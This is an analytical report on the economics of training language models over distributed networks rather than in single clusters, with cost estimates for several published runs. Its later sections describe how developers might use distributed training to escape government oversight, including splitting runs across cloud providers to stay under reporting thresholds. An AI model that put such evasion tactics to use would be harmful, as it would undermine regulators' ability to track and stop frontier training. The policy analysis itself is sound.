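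A company that needs a new site may wait much longer, especially where power is scarce. Linking its existing campuses could save more time than the slower connection adds to the run. Epoch AI mentions spreading training over more clusters as one way developers could keep increasing compute once longer runs stop making sense.

Some users have no deadline. A research group that wants a model with fully documented training data may care little whether it arrives in March or December, provided nobody else is making one. The group could in theory save money by postponing the run every year, but it would never get the model. For such a group, the pool has to cost less than a cluster does today, and the table's discounts for delay hardly apply.

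## In which arrangements, if any, is distributed training cheaper?

A developer saves money by distributing a training run only if cheaper GPU time makes up for the extra waiting, discarded work, poorer learning and overhead. Setting the two costs equal in the cost formula gives the break-even price:

break-even price ratio = [u × a × k × s ÷ (1 + o)] for the distributed run ÷ [u × a ÷ (1 + o)] for the cluster

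The ratio applies to the price per peak FLOP, p ÷ F, so it also works when the two sides use different chips. If a pool turns 20 per cent of its peak into useful FLOP, a cluster turns 35 per cent, and both have the same overhead, the ratio is 0.57. For its useful FLOP to cost no more than the cluster's, the pool has to pay at least 43 per cent less per peak FLOP.

Few sellers offer a discount that large. In 2026, H100s on Vast cost 18 per cent less than one-year contracts and 30 per cent less than neocloud rentals, and interruptible H100s cost about 23 per cent less than neocloud rentals. Bigger discounts come mainly from idle hardware or subsidies.

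### Covenant-72B: servers from anyone

Covenant-72B's nodes spent 94.5 per cent of each round computing, at about 24 per cent MFU, and 69 per cent of their submissions entered the model. Multiplied together, these figures give 16 per cent of peak, before any learning penalty. The last two columns of the table are hypothetical. The first of these assumes that the run reached the reference cluster's MFU, and the second also assumes that the network used every submission.

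| | Reference cluster | Covenant-72B | With the cluster's MFU | And every submission used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization, u | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Computing-time share, a | 0.90 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Kept share, k | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Useful share of peak, before any learning penalty | 35% | 16% | 25% | 37% |
| Discount needed to break even | – | 55% | 27% | none |
| Discount needed if s is 0.85 | – | 62% | 38% | 10% |

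The discounts assume 4 per cent overhead for the pool and 5 per cent for the cluster. They also assume that every rejected node had trained for the whole round. If none of them had, the actual run would have needed a 35 per cent discount before any learning penalty.

At October's B200 rental price, Lidin and colleagues' run would cost about $2.4 million, compared with about $1.1 million in the reference cluster, although they describe lower training costs as one of the promises of training over the internet. Each 10^18 useful FLOP would cost about $4.90 in their pool and $2.30 in the cluster. Contributors received tokens worth roughly the market rent for their machines, so the network didn't get a discount that could have made up the difference.

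Low MFU accounts for more than half of the lost output, and distance may contribute little to it. Like Covenant-72B, INTELLECT-1 used nodes with eight GPUs, which reached 43.3 per cent MFU when they weren't exchanging updates. At 16 bytes per parameter, INTELLECT-1's model filled about a quarter of each node's GPU memory, while Covenant-72B's filled about four-fifths. Tight memory is therefore a plausible cause of Covenant-72B's lower MFU, although the two runs also used different chips and software.

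Better software might recover some of this loss. But a cluster can spread a large model over many more than eight GPUs, which a pool of separate servers can't easily do. The column with the cluster's MFU is therefore optimistic for a model of this size.

The unused submissions come mostly from letting anyone join. A network of known contributors could avoid most of them, and whether it was cheaper would then depend mainly on how well the model learns.

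The result also depends on which cluster the developer could have used instead. At the Beam model's low utilization, a B200 cluster would cost $4.27 per 10^18 useful FLOP, and Covenant-72B's $4.90 is only 15 per cent more. A small team that can't match Meta's utilization pays a much smaller premium for distributing its run.

With s between 0.74 and 0.85, Covenant-72B costs 2.5 to 2.9 times as much as the reference cluster. This is close to the threefold hardware cost that Rahman simulated for 100-megabit links, but the agreement is weak confirmation because Rahman had adjusted the simulation to match Covenant-72B's compression results.

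### INTELLECT-1: servers from approved contributors

INTELLECT-1 used at most 14 nodes, or 112 H100s, so it should be compared with a small cluster. At Meta's failure rate, 112 GPUs would be interrupted about once every 19 days. A cluster that matched INTELLECT-1's 43.3 per cent model FLOP utilization and lost almost no time to failures would cost $1.87 per 10^18 useful FLOP, at October's H100 price and with 5 per cent overhead. A real cluster would cost slightly more because communication between its nodes would lower utilization.

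Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, give MFU figures that already include the time nodes spent synchronizing:

| Location of nodes | Median synchronization time | MFU | Discount needed, no learning penalty | Discount needed if s is 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange between nodes | – | 43.3% | – | – |
| United States | 103 seconds | 41.4% | 4% | 19% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 37.1% | 14% | 27% |
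| Three continents | 469 seconds | 36.0% | 17% | 29% |

The discounts are relative to the small cluster. If s is 0.85, the pool needs discounts of 19–29 per cent, close to the 18–30 per cent that Vast offered. A pool of approved servers in one region could therefore roughly match a small cluster on cost, and might be slightly cheaper.

The dates of the run suggest larger losses. Jaghouar and colleagues began the final phase at step 74,700, about 80 per cent of the way through, which implies a total of roughly 93,000 steps. If every 100 steps had taken 38 minutes plus the median time for a global synchronization, the run would have taken 30 days, but it took 42.

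Known interruptions explain only part of the difference. Training paused for 30–60 minutes whenever a new node downloaded the model, but nodes joined only every few days, so these pauses probably add up to less than a day. The team also went back to a checkpoint after four of the 12 nodes dropped out at once. Connections sometimes slowed for no clear reason, and some global synchronizations took twice the median time.

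If the contributors' GPUs were reserved for all 42 days, they computed for only about 59 per cent of that time. That lowers the useful share of peak to 25 per cent before any learning penalty, and the pool needs a 50 per cent discount if s is 0.85. The loss was smaller if contributors could use their machines for other work during the pauses.

INTELLECT-1's test scores aren't enough to determine s. Meta's original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on the same number of tokens with about 30 per cent less compute. It scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on MMLU (35.1 against 37.5) but higher on HellaSwag (78.2 against 72.3). The models had different training data, so neither result isolates the effect of slow links.

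Zhang and colleagues compared speed more directly by training a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on four servers, each with eight A800 GPUs. Each GPU processed 3,790 tokens a second with a fast cluster network and 3,670, or 3 per cent fewer, with their low-communication method over 13-gigabit Ethernet.

The quality comparison used a smaller model, with about a billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens. The distributed version averaged 50.95 on eight tests and the centralized version averaged 50.02. Most of that lead comes from a single test of yes-or-no questions, so the two versions probably learned about equally well.

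The cluster network accounts for about 15 per cent of an owner's cost. If leaving it out slowed training by only 3 per cent, each useful FLOP would cost about 13 per cent less, not counting the cost of the slower connection. But this saving comes from training with less communication, so the owner could get it with all four servers in the same room.

### Home computers

An idle RTX 5090 in an American home costs about 25 cents per 10^18 peak FLOP, less than a third of what a cluster renter pays. Overhead for Covenant-72B's validator and storage would add about 3 cents per 10^18 peak FLOP, raising the cost of a rented B200 by 4 per cent but that of the idle card by about 13 per cent.

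The American card costs 28 cents in total and matches the small cluster's cost per useful FLOP if 15 per cent of its peak becomes useful work. A German card costs 56 cents, so it needs 30 per cent.

Pluralis's 7.5-billion-parameter model is the most relevant run, since volunteers trained it. Epoch AI cites it as evidence that the method works but gives no throughput or cost. The number of card-hours would be enough for a rough cost check. For example, training a model of that size on 150 billion tokens takes about 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP. To match the small cluster's cost, idle American RTX 5090s would have to finish within about 59,000 card-hours, or 100 cards running continuously for about 25 days.

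Without such figures, the best evidence comes from data-centre GPUs on slow links:

- In the SWARM experiments, T4 GPUs with an ordinary model design reached 46 per cent of the speed they would have had on a perfect network. If gaming cards did the same, with an assumed 40 per cent MFU while computing and 10 per cent of their work lost, about 17 per cent of their peak would be useful. An American pool would then cost about $1.70 per 10^18 useful FLOP.
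- In the DiLoCoX test, A800 GPUs on 1-gigabit links achieved about 5 per cent of peak. At that rate the American pool would cost $5.70.
- Pluralis's compression could do much better if it works as well in homes as in the company's own tests. With 40 per cent MFU, 90 per cent of the time spent computing and 10 per cent of the work lost, the cost would be about 90 cents.

All three estimates exclude any learning penalty. Home connections are also usually slower than the links in the DiLoCoX test, especially for uploads. An American pool could therefore cost anywhere from half to three times as much as a small cluster, and no published run narrows that range.

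Gaming cards can also save money when training isn't distributed. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small language model trained entirely on a cluster of RTX 5090s. By the developers' estimate, the cards provided about 2.7 times as much peak compute per dollar as H200s. The developers report about 73 per cent MFU, but they calculate the peak from a weighted mix of number formats, so this figure isn't comparable with Meta's. The price advantage depends on how a developer gets the cards. At the median advertised rents in November, a peak FLOP on an RTX 5090 cost only about 14 per cent less than one on an H100.

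*Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) tests a way to train models on a single server with eight RTX 4090s. The method keeps most of the model's data in the server's ordinary memory, so the small memory of each card matters less. The server cost $2.32 an hour, compared with $8.16 for one with eight A800s. Its cost per peak FLOP was about 46 per cent lower (calculated). Using this method, the 4090 server trained every model tested at a lower cost per token than any system on the A800s.

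A developer who wants cheap gaming cards can therefore put them in one server or one room and avoid the slow links. A home pool also has to be cheaper than this setup. Its only clear price advantage is that participants already own the cards and would otherwise leave them idle.

Some participants will work for nothing or for enough to cover their electricity, but they may stop doing so as training runs grow. Long and colleagues, who work for Pluralis, put contributors' costs in large volunteer collaborations at hundreds of millions of dollars, and call such collaborations economically infeasible unless contributors can recoup those costs.

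### Interruptible machines in several clouds

A developer who can use several clouds has more chances to find a low price or a spare machine. The most direct test is the four-continent experiment that Dong and colleagues cite. Its results favoured interruptible machines, but it used only eight machines and small models.

Larger experiments used a single cloud. Athlur and colleagues rented all their low-priority GPUs in one Azure region and could not choose where in the region the machines were. With the losses in their tests, interruptible H100s would cost about as much as uninterrupted ones at autumn 2026 prices. With Bamboo's losses, they would cost about a third more.

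Training across several clouds adds transfer fees, and whether the developer can afford them depends on how often the machines synchronize. In INTELLECT-1's method, each of 14 nodes sends about 19 gigabytes per round. At an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte, each node pays 93 cents per round, or 7 per cent of the rent for eight interruptible H100s during that round. If the nodes instead exchanged full 16-bit gradients at every step, each would pay about $1.86 in fees for every 11 cents of GPU time. Low-communication training is therefore practically essential across clouds, unless the providers don't charge for traffic.

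Frequent interruptions also rule out some training methods. INTELLECT-1 paused the whole run while a new node downloaded the model, which took 30–60 minutes. If 14 interruptible nodes each had a 10 per cent chance of being interrupted every hour, as in the harsher cloud tests, a replacement would arrive about every 43 minutes, and the run would hardly ever make progress.

Jaghouar and colleagues also built a version in which the other nodes keep training during the download and the new node joins at the next synchronization. They decided against it because the loss rose briefly when new nodes started, but a developer with frequent interruptions would have little choice but to use it.

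If each node lasts ten hours on average, it wastes around 15 per cent of its time, because it spends about 45 minutes downloading the model and 23 minutes waiting for the next round, and loses half a round when it disappears. With INTELLECT-1's MFU, the transfer fees above and s at 0.85, 10^18 useful FLOP would cost about $2.20 if all the nodes were in the United States and $2.55 if they were on three continents, compared with $1.87 on the small cluster.

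If interruptions were rare, the American pool would cost about $1.90 and roughly break even. Interruptible machines used to be much cheaper than this. Athlur and colleagues paid a fifth to a quarter of the dedicated price, a discount that would more than offset all these losses. A glut of GPUs could bring such prices back.

### Linked campuses

Large companies can avoid most of the losses seen in internet pools by building faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, works out what this would take for a 10-gigawatt training run. Its design places 23 data centres in the eastern United States near existing gas power plants that each have 300–800 megawatts of spare capacity. About 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre would connect the data centres in a ring.

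The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs, enough to complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. They use ordinary data parallelism and synchronize at every step, so the model learns as it would on one campus and s equals 1.

The calculation goes as follows:

1. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.
2. Extrapolating from smaller experiments, Epoch AI estimates that batches can reach 1.1 billion tokens before the extra data in each step becomes much less useful. That gives about 1.8 million steps of just under five seconds each.
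3. To add no more than 5 per cent to the run, each synchronization has to finish within a quarter of a second.
4. Light in fibre needs about 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 kilometres, so distance uses up only a tenth of that time.
5. Sending the gradients in the remaining time takes 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The whole exchange then takes about 220 milliseconds.

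The fibre would cost about $290 million to install and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 0.5 per cent of the $90 billion that Epoch AI estimates for building the data centres, or less than 0.2 per cent if the $150 billion for servers is included.

In the cost formula, the network adds almost nothing to p and synchronization lowers a by at most 5 per cent. An efficient owner's cost would rise from $1.11 to about $1.17 per 10^18 useful FLOP, and by less if the sites kept computing during part of the synchronization. The estimate leaves out the harder engineering, the extra points of failure and the work of getting permits in several states.

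Cheaper electricity could hardly offset even this small loss, since it would have to be nearly free. The financial case for linked campuses is that they can start sooner. A linked run of 100 days takes five days longer than it would on a single campus, but a company that waits for one huge site has no GPU-hours in the meantime.

How much time a company would save is uncertain. Epoch AI reports that requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months, and every site in its design is larger than that, so splitting the run doesn't by itself avoid the queue. The plan depends on utilities letting data centres use spare capacity sooner, perhaps in return for cutting their demand at peak times. One study that Epoch AI cites found 76 gigawatts of spare capacity if data centres reduced their use for about 22 hours a year, or 0.25 per cent of the time.

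Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites as large as they can and link several only when one location can't supply enough power. A single site is simpler to run and can support future training methods that need more communication. Plans at the time fit this prediction. xAI intended to expand its Memphis site from 350 megawatts to 1.5 gigawatts, and the builder Crusoe said its Wyoming site could eventually reach 10 gigawatts.

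Linked training had already begun on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested it on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. By December, Epoch AI reported that Microsoft, Google and other large companies were building linked gigawatt-scale data centres.

### Work that needs little communication

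A model that fits on one server can train without any outside network. A developer who needs many separate models of this size, for instance to compare settings or adapt a model to different customers, can train each one on its own server. Slow links then don't lower a, and s stays at 1.

For these jobs, a developer would save nearly the full marketplace discount. At INTELLECT-1's 43.3 per cent MFU, an H100 server at the November price on Lium would deliver 10^18 useful FLOP for about $1.22. The same work would cost about $1.44 on an interruptible server, before counting time lost to interruptions, and $1.87 at the neocloud price. Lium's price may include a subsidy paid in tokens. A developer who doesn't trust the hosts might also repeat one job in 20 as a check, which would add 5 per cent to the cost.

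Distributed training could also be cheaper for larger models when they are trained with reinforcement learning. Scattered machines can generate the answers that the model learns from, while one well-connected group of GPUs updates the model.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a run of this kind with a 32-billion-parameter model, to which anyone could contribute computing power. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part. Each node downloads the current model, generates answers and sends them back. At 16 bits per parameter, the model is 64 gigabytes and takes about 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits a second. The answers are only text, so the traffic suits home connections with slow uploads.

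In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the nodes don't have to stop while a new version of the model arrives. They can keep using one that is typically two to five steps out of date, and the training GPUs recalculate what they need with the latest version.

Updating the model takes more FLOP per token than generating text, since the backward pass needs about twice as many as the forward pass. But generation takes more GPU time, because the model produces one token at a time and the chip spends much of that time fetching parameters from memory.

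In INTELLECT-2, the nodes that generated answers used four times as much compute as those that trained the model. Part of the difference comes from discarded answers. If all the answers to a problem score equally well, they are useless for training, so the system throws them away. A centralized run could use the same filter, so distribution isn't the reason for this extra compute.

With a 4:1 split, generation takes about 80 per cent of the computing. Using interruptible GPUs for it at 23 per cent off would lower the total cost by up to 18 per cent, less the cost of checking answers and replacing unfinished ones.

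Gaming cards could save more, because generation depends more on memory speed than on peak FLOP. By Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 5090's memory delivers about 1.8 terabytes a second and the H100's delivers 3.35. At typical rents in autumn 2026, the RTX 5090 costs about half as much as the H100 for the same memory speed. Halving the cost of generation would cut the cost of the whole run by about 40 per cent.

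That is an upper estimate. A 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits fills the memory of two RTX 5090s and leaves no working space, so it would have to be split across more cards or stored at lower precision. A chip with more memory can also work on more answers at once, which reduces the time spent fetching parameters for each answer.

Prime Intellect had already built software for distributed reinforcement learning, but it carried out the larger run for its next model, INTELLECT-3, in one cluster, which raises doubts about how large the saving is in practice. Epoch AI doesn't explain the choice. The run also included fine-tuning on existing examples, which needs the same frequent communication as ordinary training, and a company that has rented a cluster for one stage may find it easier to use it for the others. Prime Intellect may also have valued speed or reliability more than cheaper GPU-hours.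 Epoch AI takes the run's success as a sign that larger distributed runs are possible, but that success is equally consistent with a cluster being the better choice at that size.

### Estimated costs

The table gives the calculated range of relative cost for each arrangement and the cluster a developer would most likely use instead. A relative cost below 1 means distributed training is cheaper. The ranges combine measurements from different runs with the assumptions above, and exclude staff costs and the cost of finishing later. For Covenant-72B, the low end assumes that no rejected node had trained and that there was no learning penalty.

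| Arrangement | Cost per 10^18 useful FLOP | Cluster alternative | Relative cost | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers from anyone, as in Covenant-72B | $3.40–6.60 | $2.30, reference cluster | 1.5–2.9 | Unused work and learning penalty |
| Approved servers, as in INTELLECT-1, at 18–30% below the neocloud price | $1.60–3.10 | $1.87, small cluster | 0.9–1.6 | Time lost between rounds |
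| Idle gaming cards in American homes | $0.90–5.70 | $1.87, small cluster | 0.5–3.0 | No measured costs from a home run |
| Interruptible H100s | $1.85–2.55 | $1.87, small cluster | 1.0–1.4 | Frequency of interruptions |
| Linked campuses of one company | $1.11–1.17 | $1.11, efficient owner | 1.0–1.05 | Engineering and permits |
| Separate jobs that fit on one server | $1.20–1.45 | $1.87, same server at the neocloud price | 0.65–0.8 | Trust in hosts and token subsidies |
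| Reinforcement learning with scattered generation | – | The same run in one cluster | 0.6–1.0 | Whether the model fits on cheap cards |

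## What does resistance to outside control cost, and who would pay for it?

At October's rental prices, Covenant-72B would cost about $1.3 million more to train in its pool than in the reference cluster. A developer might pay this to make it harder for outsiders to stop the run or take away the model. The amount of protection depends on who might interfere.

A government can require licences, impose duties on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, or restrict who may buy advanced chips. A supplier can end a contract for machines, close a storage account or withdraw a finished model. Governments often act through suppliers, because one large company is easier to reach than all its customers.

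The White House used export controls in June 2026 to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic, according to *AI #173* from the newsletter thezvi. Both were still unavailable a week later. Earlier in the year, the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House had no specific legal authority to block the model, and Anthropic could in theory have refused.

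Both interventions affected finished models. A customer who had trained a separate model in an ordinary cluster and kept a copy could have continued using it, just like one who had trained over the internet. Distributed training matters more when someone might stop the training itself.

| Possible interference | Arrangement that makes it harder | Cost relative to a cluster (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
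| A laboratory withdraws its model | Train in any cluster, or download an open model, and keep a copy | 1.0 or less |
| A cloud company ends a contract | Approved servers from several providers | 0.9–1.6 |
| Any one owner withdraws machines | Servers from anyone, as in Covenant-72B | 1.5–2.9 |
| A government restricts data-centre chips | Home computers | 0.5–3.0, with no measured costs |

Protection from control by a single cloud company may cost little or nothing. The cost of protection from government control is harder to estimate, because no project has trained a leading model without data-centre chips.

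### Why oversight depends on large sites

A site that uses hundreds of megawatts needs permits, a grid connection and very large buildings, so a government can easily find it. The government can also order its owner to stop. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring and regulating AI depend on models trained over the internet staying far behind the leading models.

Kryś and colleagues describe several ways distributed training could weaken this kind of oversight. A developer could split a run between cloud companies so that none of them sees a workload large enough to report. They call this compute structuring, and expect it to be hard to detect unless the cloud companies share information. A network with no central coordinator would leave a government with no obvious party to hold responsible or order to stop. Distributed training could also let more groups train capable models,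 which would matter most if the companies that now release open models stopped doing so.

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful, because low-communication training lets developers use scattered chips but doesn't reduce the number they need. They suggest that the rules could put more emphasis on memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, think the fears are overstated. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a leading training run, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies could share the data they already collect on how much computing their customers use.

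The number of owners matters more for oversight than the number of sites, because one company can own many sites. By Epoch AI's count, the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, and the largest site held less than 2 per cent of that total. That small share doesn't necessarily mean the other chips are hard to monitor.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats the risk as more serious, warning that governments could lose the ability to detect leading training runs within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. It relies heavily on Kryś and colleagues for its technical evidence, so it adds little independent support. Epoch AI doubts that internet projects will gather enough chips to catch up before 2030.

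Reinforcement learning could change this sooner. Kryś and colleagues estimate that it can involve 1,000 forward passes for each backward pass, so the machines rarely need to synchronize. Distributing this stage might cost no more than running it on a cluster, which would remove the premium for resisting outside control. But the developer still has to start from a trained model, as with INTELLECT-2.

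### How close are distributed runs to the legal thresholds?

The European Union treats a language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as a general-purpose model, and one trained with more than 10^25 as a possible systemic risk, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. By April 2026, 12 notable models in Epoch AI's database had crossed the higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, which dates from 2023.

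California's threshold is 10^26 operations. Operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward it, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, uses the same number. It was still in committee as of September 2026, and one of its sponsors hoped for a November hearing, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

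| Run or threshold | FLOP | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 0.13× |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | 0.21× |
| Nous Research's Consilience 40B (calculated) | 2.9 × 10^23 | 0.6× |
| Covenant-72B (calculated) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1× |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | 21× |
| California and the FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | 208× |

Two distributed runs are therefore above the EU's lower threshold, but none of those listed comes near the higher ones. At the 20-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured, the largest distributed runs would reach 10^25 FLOP about a year after Covenant-72B and 10^26 after about 21 months. Growth may already have slowed. Seven months after news of Covenant-72B's completion, Allen and colleagues knew of no larger run, although the trend implied one nearly six times as large.

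The thresholds apply to all FLOP, not just useful FLOP, so they are stricter for distributed runs. If a pool uses just under 10^26 FLOP at a learning efficiency of 0.74–0.85, a cluster could match its model with 7.4–8.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the pool needs six times as much compute as a cluster, the cluster could match it with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer who distributes a run to avoid a threshold would therefore get a worse model than a cluster could train within the same legal limit.

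### What the premium comes to in dollars

The next table uses the reference cluster's price of $2.30 per 10^18 useful FLOP and assumes that it holds for runs of any size. In practice, buying enough GPU time for the larger run could push up the market price.

| Cost relative to the reference cluster | 10^24 useful FLOP | 10^26 useful FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | $2.3 million | $230 million |
| 2× | $4.6 million | $460 million |
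| 3× | $6.9 million | $690 million |
| 6× | $13.8 million | $1.38 billion |

Covenant-72B falls between the 1× and 3× rows. The 6× row corresponds to Epoch AI's naive estimate of the learning penalty with 10,000 nodes, but the cost could be higher. If a pool of that size also had Covenant-72B's low utilization and unused work, the total would be about 13 times the cluster's cost, or $2.9 billion for the larger run.

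The premium is also higher for anyone who owns an efficient cluster. They could train the larger model on it for about $111 million, so a pool that costs three times as much as renting a cluster would cost six times as much as using their own.

### Who could afford it?

Hobbyists could plausibly share the cost of the smaller run. If gaming cards turned 17 per cent of their peak into useful work, as in the earlier estimate based on SWARM, 10^24 useful FLOP would take about 8 million hours on an RTX 5090. Ten thousand American owners running their cards continuously could finish in 33 days, for about $170 each. No home pool has demonstrated this efficiency, and a learning penalty would raise the cost.

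The same 10,000 owners would need about nine years to produce 10^26 useful FLOP. Folding@home had around 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues. That many RTX 5090s could finish in about four months, but each owner would pay around $600. Folding@home's volunteers were contributing to medical research, and a language model might not attract as many people.

Groups that train open models could afford the smaller run too. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that start-ups working on decentralized training had raised about $145 million in total. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use 3–10 per cent of that if it cost two to six times as much as on a cluster. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost more than the full $145 million even at the cluster's price. Token rewards wouldn't easily pay for it either. At May 2026 prices, all the TAO that Bittensor issues in a year would be worth about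 $366 million, less than the $460 million that the run would cost at twice the cluster's price.

These groups also have cheaper ways to stay independent. They can rent a cluster, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-3, and publish the finished model so that other people hold copies. Or they can start from a model that another company has released. A group that only wants a model nobody can withdraw has little reason to spend millions on one that performs worse than those it can download for free.

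Firms that can't buy enough advanced chips have a stronger motive to pay for resistance to outside control, and often more money. DeepSeek raised $7.5 billion in 2026, according to thezvi. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take only 18 per cent of that, even at six times what the run would cost on a cluster. But DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

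Distributed training would make that shortage worse. If it took two to six times as many GPU-hours, 16,000 chips would do the work of about 2,700–8,000 in a cluster. DeepSeek would benefit only if it could use chips that belong to someone else. Huawei expected to make 750,000 chips in 2026 for all Chinese AI companies, so Liang's 200,000 would be more than a quarter of them. His competitors would have to give up their own training. A government that forced them to share could put the chips in one place and avoid the extra GPU-hours.

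Michael Kratsios, a senior US official, claims that Moonshot, another Chinese company, got around the chip shortage by training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips that were smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. If he is right, gaps in export controls made distributed training unnecessary. Closing those gaps would increase demand for alternatives but also leave fewer chips for a pool to use.

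States can afford any of the sums in the table, but they have little need to escape their own rules, and a state with enough chips can build a cluster on its own territory. A state would have more reason to pay the premium if it had agreed to an international limit on training and wanted to break it, or if it feared an attack on a single site. In those cases, a few hundred million dollars would be unlikely to change its decision.

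### Does the premium deter anyone?

Epoch AI argues that governments can regulate leading models fairly easily as long as only a handful of large companies find it economical to train them, in large data centres or sites linked by dedicated fibre. This is convincing for a company that can lawfully use a cluster. The company pays C for the model in any case, so it should choose a pool that costs m times as much only if

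value of being harder to control > (m − 1) × C

An actor with no lawful way to use a cluster has to compare the full cost with the value of having the model at all:

value of the model > m × C

A 10^26 FLOP run at three times the cluster's cost is worthwhile for the lawful company only if it values the extra freedom at more than $460 million, and for the other actor only if it values the model at more than $690 million. DeepSeek's investors valued the company at $50 billion, and a company in its position might pay $690 million to remain competitive.

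A company that can use a cluster would gain little legal protection by paying the premium. The FRONTIER Act's duties would apply to any entity that trains a model above the threshold or initiates its training, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The summary lists no exemption for scattered machines. Breaking the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, so the $460 million premium equals 460 days of the maximum penalty for one violation. Obeying the rules would almost certainly cost less than the premium.

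Paying the premium could increase a developer's legal duties. The bill has a stricter tier for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A 10^26 FLOP training run that cost six times as much as it would on the cluster would meet the spending threshold by itself if the developer paid for it directly.

So the premium strongly deters companies that have a lawful alternative, but does little to deter rich actors that don't. Hardware is what limits those actors. Covenant-72B's contributors could perform about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 8.6 months, which Epoch AI estimates is the longest sensible run. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in that time would take about 65 times as many machines, or roughly 9,000 B200s contributing at once, not counting any extra compute needed to offset poorer learning. A restriction on chips therefore affects a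 distributed run at least as much as a centralized one.

### How hard would existing networks be to stop?

Covenant-72B let anyone join without approval, unlike INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, so it could survive the loss of any one contributor. It still depended on a few things that every participant had to use:

- **Data-centre servers.** Lidin and colleagues expected each node to have at least eight B200s. At $40,000 per chip, the chips alone cost about $320,000. Export controls can restrict such chips, and on average only about 24 nodes were active at once.
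- **One company's storage.** If Cloudflare had closed the participants' storage accounts, the nodes could have continued training for a while, but they could no longer have combined their work.
- **A validator.** Whoever ran it could exclude a participant's updates.
- **One blockchain.** Covenant AI's later dispute with Bittensor's co-founder shows that a project's income there can depend on a few large token holders.

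Covenant AI was also hard to replace, since it chose the training data and adjusted the schedule and settings during the run. An order to the company to stop might not have shut down every machine, but the run would have lost the people who made those decisions.

Some of these dependencies would be cheap to reduce. By the earlier estimates, a second validator and a second copy of the stored updates would add about $36,000 a month, or 4 per cent of the cost of the nodes, if the second storage provider charged nothing for downloads. The software would also have to handle disagreements between validators. This would protect a project from a supplier that changed its terms or went out of business, but it wouldn't reduce the project's need for B200s.

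Larger models could increase that need. A model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3, needs about 6.5 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. One copy would need five of Covenant-72B's servers. The participants could spread it over the internet and wait longer, or each node could become a small cluster with a fast internal network. Few people own such clusters, so the pool would become easier to monitor as its models grew.

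Training on home computers depends less on hardware that governments now restrict, because the owners already have their graphics cards and can't lose them to an export rule. But the largest volunteer-trained model that Epoch AI describes has 7.5 billion parameters. A pool of home computers also still needs someone to write the software, choose the data and decide which updates to accept.

Linked campuses offer almost no resistance to government control. One company would own all 23 sites in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, and Heim and Pilz expect the large fibre projects that connect such sites to be easy to track.

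A government can also intervene after training. Copies of a published model are hard to recall, but Kryś and colleagues note that running one at scale still takes specialized chips, usually in large clusters that most people can't afford. A pool that trained a leading model would need a second network to serve it to many users, or its owners would have to rent from the cloud companies they had paid extra to avoid.
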